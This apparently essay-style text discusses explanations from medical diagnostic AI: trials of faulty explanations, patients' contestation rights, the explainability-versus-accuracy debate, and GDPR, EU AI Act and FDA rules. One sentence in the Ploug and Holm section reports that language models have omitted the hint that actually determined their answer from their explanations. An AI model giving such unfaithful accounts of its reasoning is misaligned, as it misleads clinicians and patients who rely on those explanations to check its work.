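A small extra test can show whether doctors read the answers critically. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a study in which clinicians adjusting insulin doses received faulty explanations in ten cases. The researchers had shuffled the findings and their stated contributions without telling the clinicians. A diagnostic version would attach faulty reasons to some correct diagnoses. If doctors found those reasons as convincing as the real ones, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

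The trial needs enough wrong diagnoses to give a clear result. Suppose doctors catch 30 percent of errors without the exchange, and the hospital wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 50 percent. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

wrong diagnoses per group, if every judgement is independent. Judgements by the same doctor tend to be similar. If each doctor sees six wrong diagnoses and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1, the number rises by half, to 135, which means about 23 doctors per group.

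The results also need adjusting before a hospital can apply them, because a test contains far more wrong diagnoses than ordinary practice does. Suppose free questioning raises the share of wrong diagnoses caught from 30 to 50 percent, but also the share of right diagnoses rejected from 10 to 15 percent. The table shows the effect on 1,000 patients at two error rates.

| How often the system is wrong | Extra errors caught | Extra right diagnoses rejected |
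|---|---|---|
| 50% (in the test) | 100 | 25 |
| 10% (in the hospital) | 20 | 45 |

Questioning the system seems clearly worthwhile in the test, but in the hospital, doctors would reject more than two additional correct diagnoses for every additional error they caught. That could still be worthwhile if rejecting a correct diagnosis leads only to another blood test, while accepting a wrong one leaves leukemia untreated.

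## Meeting what patients and regulators can require

Patients and regulators, like doctors, have reasons to question a diagnostic system. The woman with suspected anemia may want to know whether a program had any part in her diagnosis, which none of the seven questions covers. A regulator may want to know which patients the developers tested the program on, and a good answer to the scope question already includes this. Designers therefore need to know which demands their existing records can meet and which require more than those records.

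### A patient's right to contest a diagnosis

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, propose that patients be able to contest a diagnosis made with AI. They start from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people contest certain automated decisions. They argue that such a right must include the information patients need to disagree effectively, because a patient who can only say "I disagree" gains little from it. They list 13 items of information under four headings, which the table condenses.

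| Dimension | What the patient may ask | What the question concerns | Closest of the seven questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What types of data about me did the system use, and where did they come from? | This diagnosis | Grounds |
| Bias | What data did the system learn from, who labelled them, and how did anyone test for bias? | The system | Scope, in part |
| Performance | How accurate is the system, and which tests showed this? | The system | Confidence, in part |
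| Performance | Which findings mattered most, what are the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would reopen the decision? | This diagnosis | Grounds, rivals and change |
| Division of labour | What did the AI do, what did the staff do, and who is responsible? | How the hospital uses the system | None |

Ploug and Holm have a good reason to include both kinds of question under performance. A patient who objects only that the system is sometimes wrong has not identified anything it should have considered. To make a specific objection, the patient needs to know the main findings and the alternatives.

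The questions about bias can reveal problems that no answer about a single patient would show. Ploug and Holm cite a study of a widely used prediction algorithm with a racial bias. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A black patient who asked why the algorithm had given them a low score could have received a faithful answer without discovering the bias, because it appears only when someone compares many patients. If a patient can show that bias is a real possibility, Ploug and Holm would also give them a right to an individual investigation, for example by rerunning the case with altered details.

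The proposal has no equivalent of the warrant or contrary-findings questions. It requires the system to list the alternatives with their probabilities, but not to explain why they are less likely. The woman could learn that she had a 6 percent chance of having leukemia without learning that her blood contained no blasts.

Ploug and Holm say that their requirements call for little information about how a system reaches its decisions, and so would not make any type of AI less accurate. This seems too optimistic when it comes to identifying the findings that mattered most. A neural network's developers have to estimate which findings those were, and language models have left the hint that determined their answer out of their explanations. A hospital that insisted on a verified account of the most important findings might have to reject some accurate systems.

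Few patients are likely to use the right, because most will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. Ploug and Holm therefore want hospitals to tell every patient when a clinician has used AI advice, but to keep the other items available rather than give all 13 to everyone. They also want staff trained to explain them. They would hold doctors to a similar but not identical standard, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022) lengthens the list to 14 items.

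### Do patients need reasons, or only accuracy?

Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend over time. The two authors most often cited as opponents were Floridi, who wants to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics, and London, who thinks accuracy matters more.

London notes that doctors often use a treatment without knowing how it works or what causes the disease, if trials show that it helps. Theories about mechanisms have often proved less reliable than careful testing. If doctors can accept an unexplained drug because of its results, London sees no reason to treat an unexplained program differently.

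Blackman and Veerapen quote two replies. The first is that drug trial results transfer to new settings better than results from trials of AI systems. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. The second is that a doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works still knows why she chose it for this patient, and could decide against it if the patient's age or ethnicity were rare among the trial participants. A doctor using an opaque program doesn't know which factors led to its conclusion.

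The second reply shows that London's argument applies mainly to the warrant question, which a system can answer by citing a source instead of explaining a mechanism. But the doctor who prescribes lithium can answer the grounds and scope questions, so the comparison gives no reason to excuse a program from answering them.

Accuracy could still matter more than reasons in practice. Suppose, hypothetically, that an opaque system correctly diagnoses 920 of 1,000 patients, and a system that gives reasons correctly diagnoses 900. If doctors accept every diagnosis the opaque system proposes, the other system does better only if its reasons lead doctors to correct at least 21 more wrong diagnoses than the right ones they overturn. Experiments on explanations have produced mixed results, so nobody can assume this will happen. A hospital also cannot assume that the opaque system will be as accurate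 for its own patients.

Some also argue that patients cannot give informed consent without understanding how the system reached its diagnosis. Opponents reply that consent requires patients to understand the likely benefits and harms, and that they can do so without knowing how the program works. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, set this dispute aside and ask what doctors gain from being given reasons. They accept that researchers can test an opaque model for accuracy and fairness by comparing its output with existing data.

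Lim and colleagues give the example of a doctor who favours one treatment when a model recommends another. She sees that the model used the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. In a different case, the model might have made a rare mistake about ethnicity, and she could catch it. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that she would also have reached the better treatment in the first case by following an opaque model, but she would have learned nothing to use with later patients. They conclude that transparency is a reason to prefer a model, but one that a hospital must weigh against possible gains in accuracy and efficiency.

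On this view, patients benefit from having a doctor who can examine the reasons, even if they never ask for them. Without such a doctor, the result is what Gerdes (2025) calls "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows a recommendation that nobody can explain and the patient follows the doctor. In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) calls for useful explanations together with thorough testing in real clinics. That seems the most defensible position, since neither can replace the other.

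Blackman and Veerapen add that many arguments for explainability assume that using an opaque tool means letting it decide alone. They find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling, but not the case against all opaque tools. European data protection law makes a similar distinction.

### European rights to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what an organisation must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was good.

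The CJEU held that the GDPR gives such a person a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. However complex the calculation, the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so a raw trace like MYCIN's would probably fail. In a case like this one, the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to an answer to the change question.

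The words "actually applied" matter most for a designer, because they seem to rule out a plausible explanation that is written afterwards and doesn't match what the system did. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must still show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it probably doesn't cover a diagnosis that a doctor has really examined. It is less clear whether it covers one where the doctor approves whatever the program proposes. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. That ruling concerned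 contracts, and a court might not extend it to hospitals. If a court did, patients would have a stronger right to an explanation when doctors checked the program less. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so a hospital could not let a program diagnose alone just because it explains its conclusions well.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people another right to an explanation, but it does not cover diagnostic devices as such. It applies to decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with one exception, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that the person considers harmful. That person can ask the deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Annex III includes emergency patient triage,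 but not diagnosis in general. Medical devices come under the high-risk rules through Annex I instead. The woman could therefore use Article 86 to ask what part a triage program played in making her wait, but not what part a diagnostic device played in the rejection of leukemia.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

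### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether a program counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its reasoning. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency applies the law's four criteria. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as symptoms and laboratory results, and it must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. Its maker must also intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

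To meet this last criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the input it needs, why each item is relevant, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation
- information about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected values

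The guidance is not binding, and a maker can use another approach that achieves the same result. Software that fails the test remains a device under FDA oversight, but it isn't banned.

One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail the agency expects. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provided a summary of its performance, but it still fails because clinicians can't see exactly which information it considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

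In the woman's case, a program that read the laboratory's written report of spherical red cells could qualify for the exclusion, but one that examined the slide itself could not, however well it explained its diagnosis, because it would be analysing an image.

The program could also fail to qualify because she is in the emergency department. The FDA thinks clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so a maker can't be sure whether a suspicion of leukemia would.

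The guidance is weakest on rival diagnoses. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", provided the software meets the other conditions. But the software determines which alternatives are improbable, and a doctor who sees only one diagnosis can't dispute that. If the program wrongly ruled out leukemia, the doctor might never learn that it had been a candidate.

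### What the rules leave out

The table compares the legal rules with the seven questions. The last column lists what each rule does not expressly require, although a court or regulator could interpret its general wording to require more.

| Rule | Who may ask | Who must answer | What the answer must contain | Questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | A person subject to a fully automated decision | The organisation responsible for the data | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result | Warrant, rivals, contrary findings, confidence and scope; change is optional |
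| AI Act, Article 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision covered by the article | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | All except part of grounds |
| FDA's independent-review criterion | Nobody has to ask, because clinicians should receive the information with the software | The maker, if it wants the exclusion | Inputs, method, sources, validation results, intended patients and missing data | Rivals, unexplained findings, and which result would change the diagnosis |

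None of the three rules expressly requires a system to show why it rejected another disease or what its diagnosis leaves unexplained. A hospital that wants this information has to require it in the purchase contract. The contract should also require a document covering the training data, the people who labelled them, the tests for bias and the measured accuracy. These facts are the same for every patient, and the hospital can't work them out for itself later. The hospital itself has to record in each patient's file what the program proposed, which clinician reviewed it and who made the final decision.
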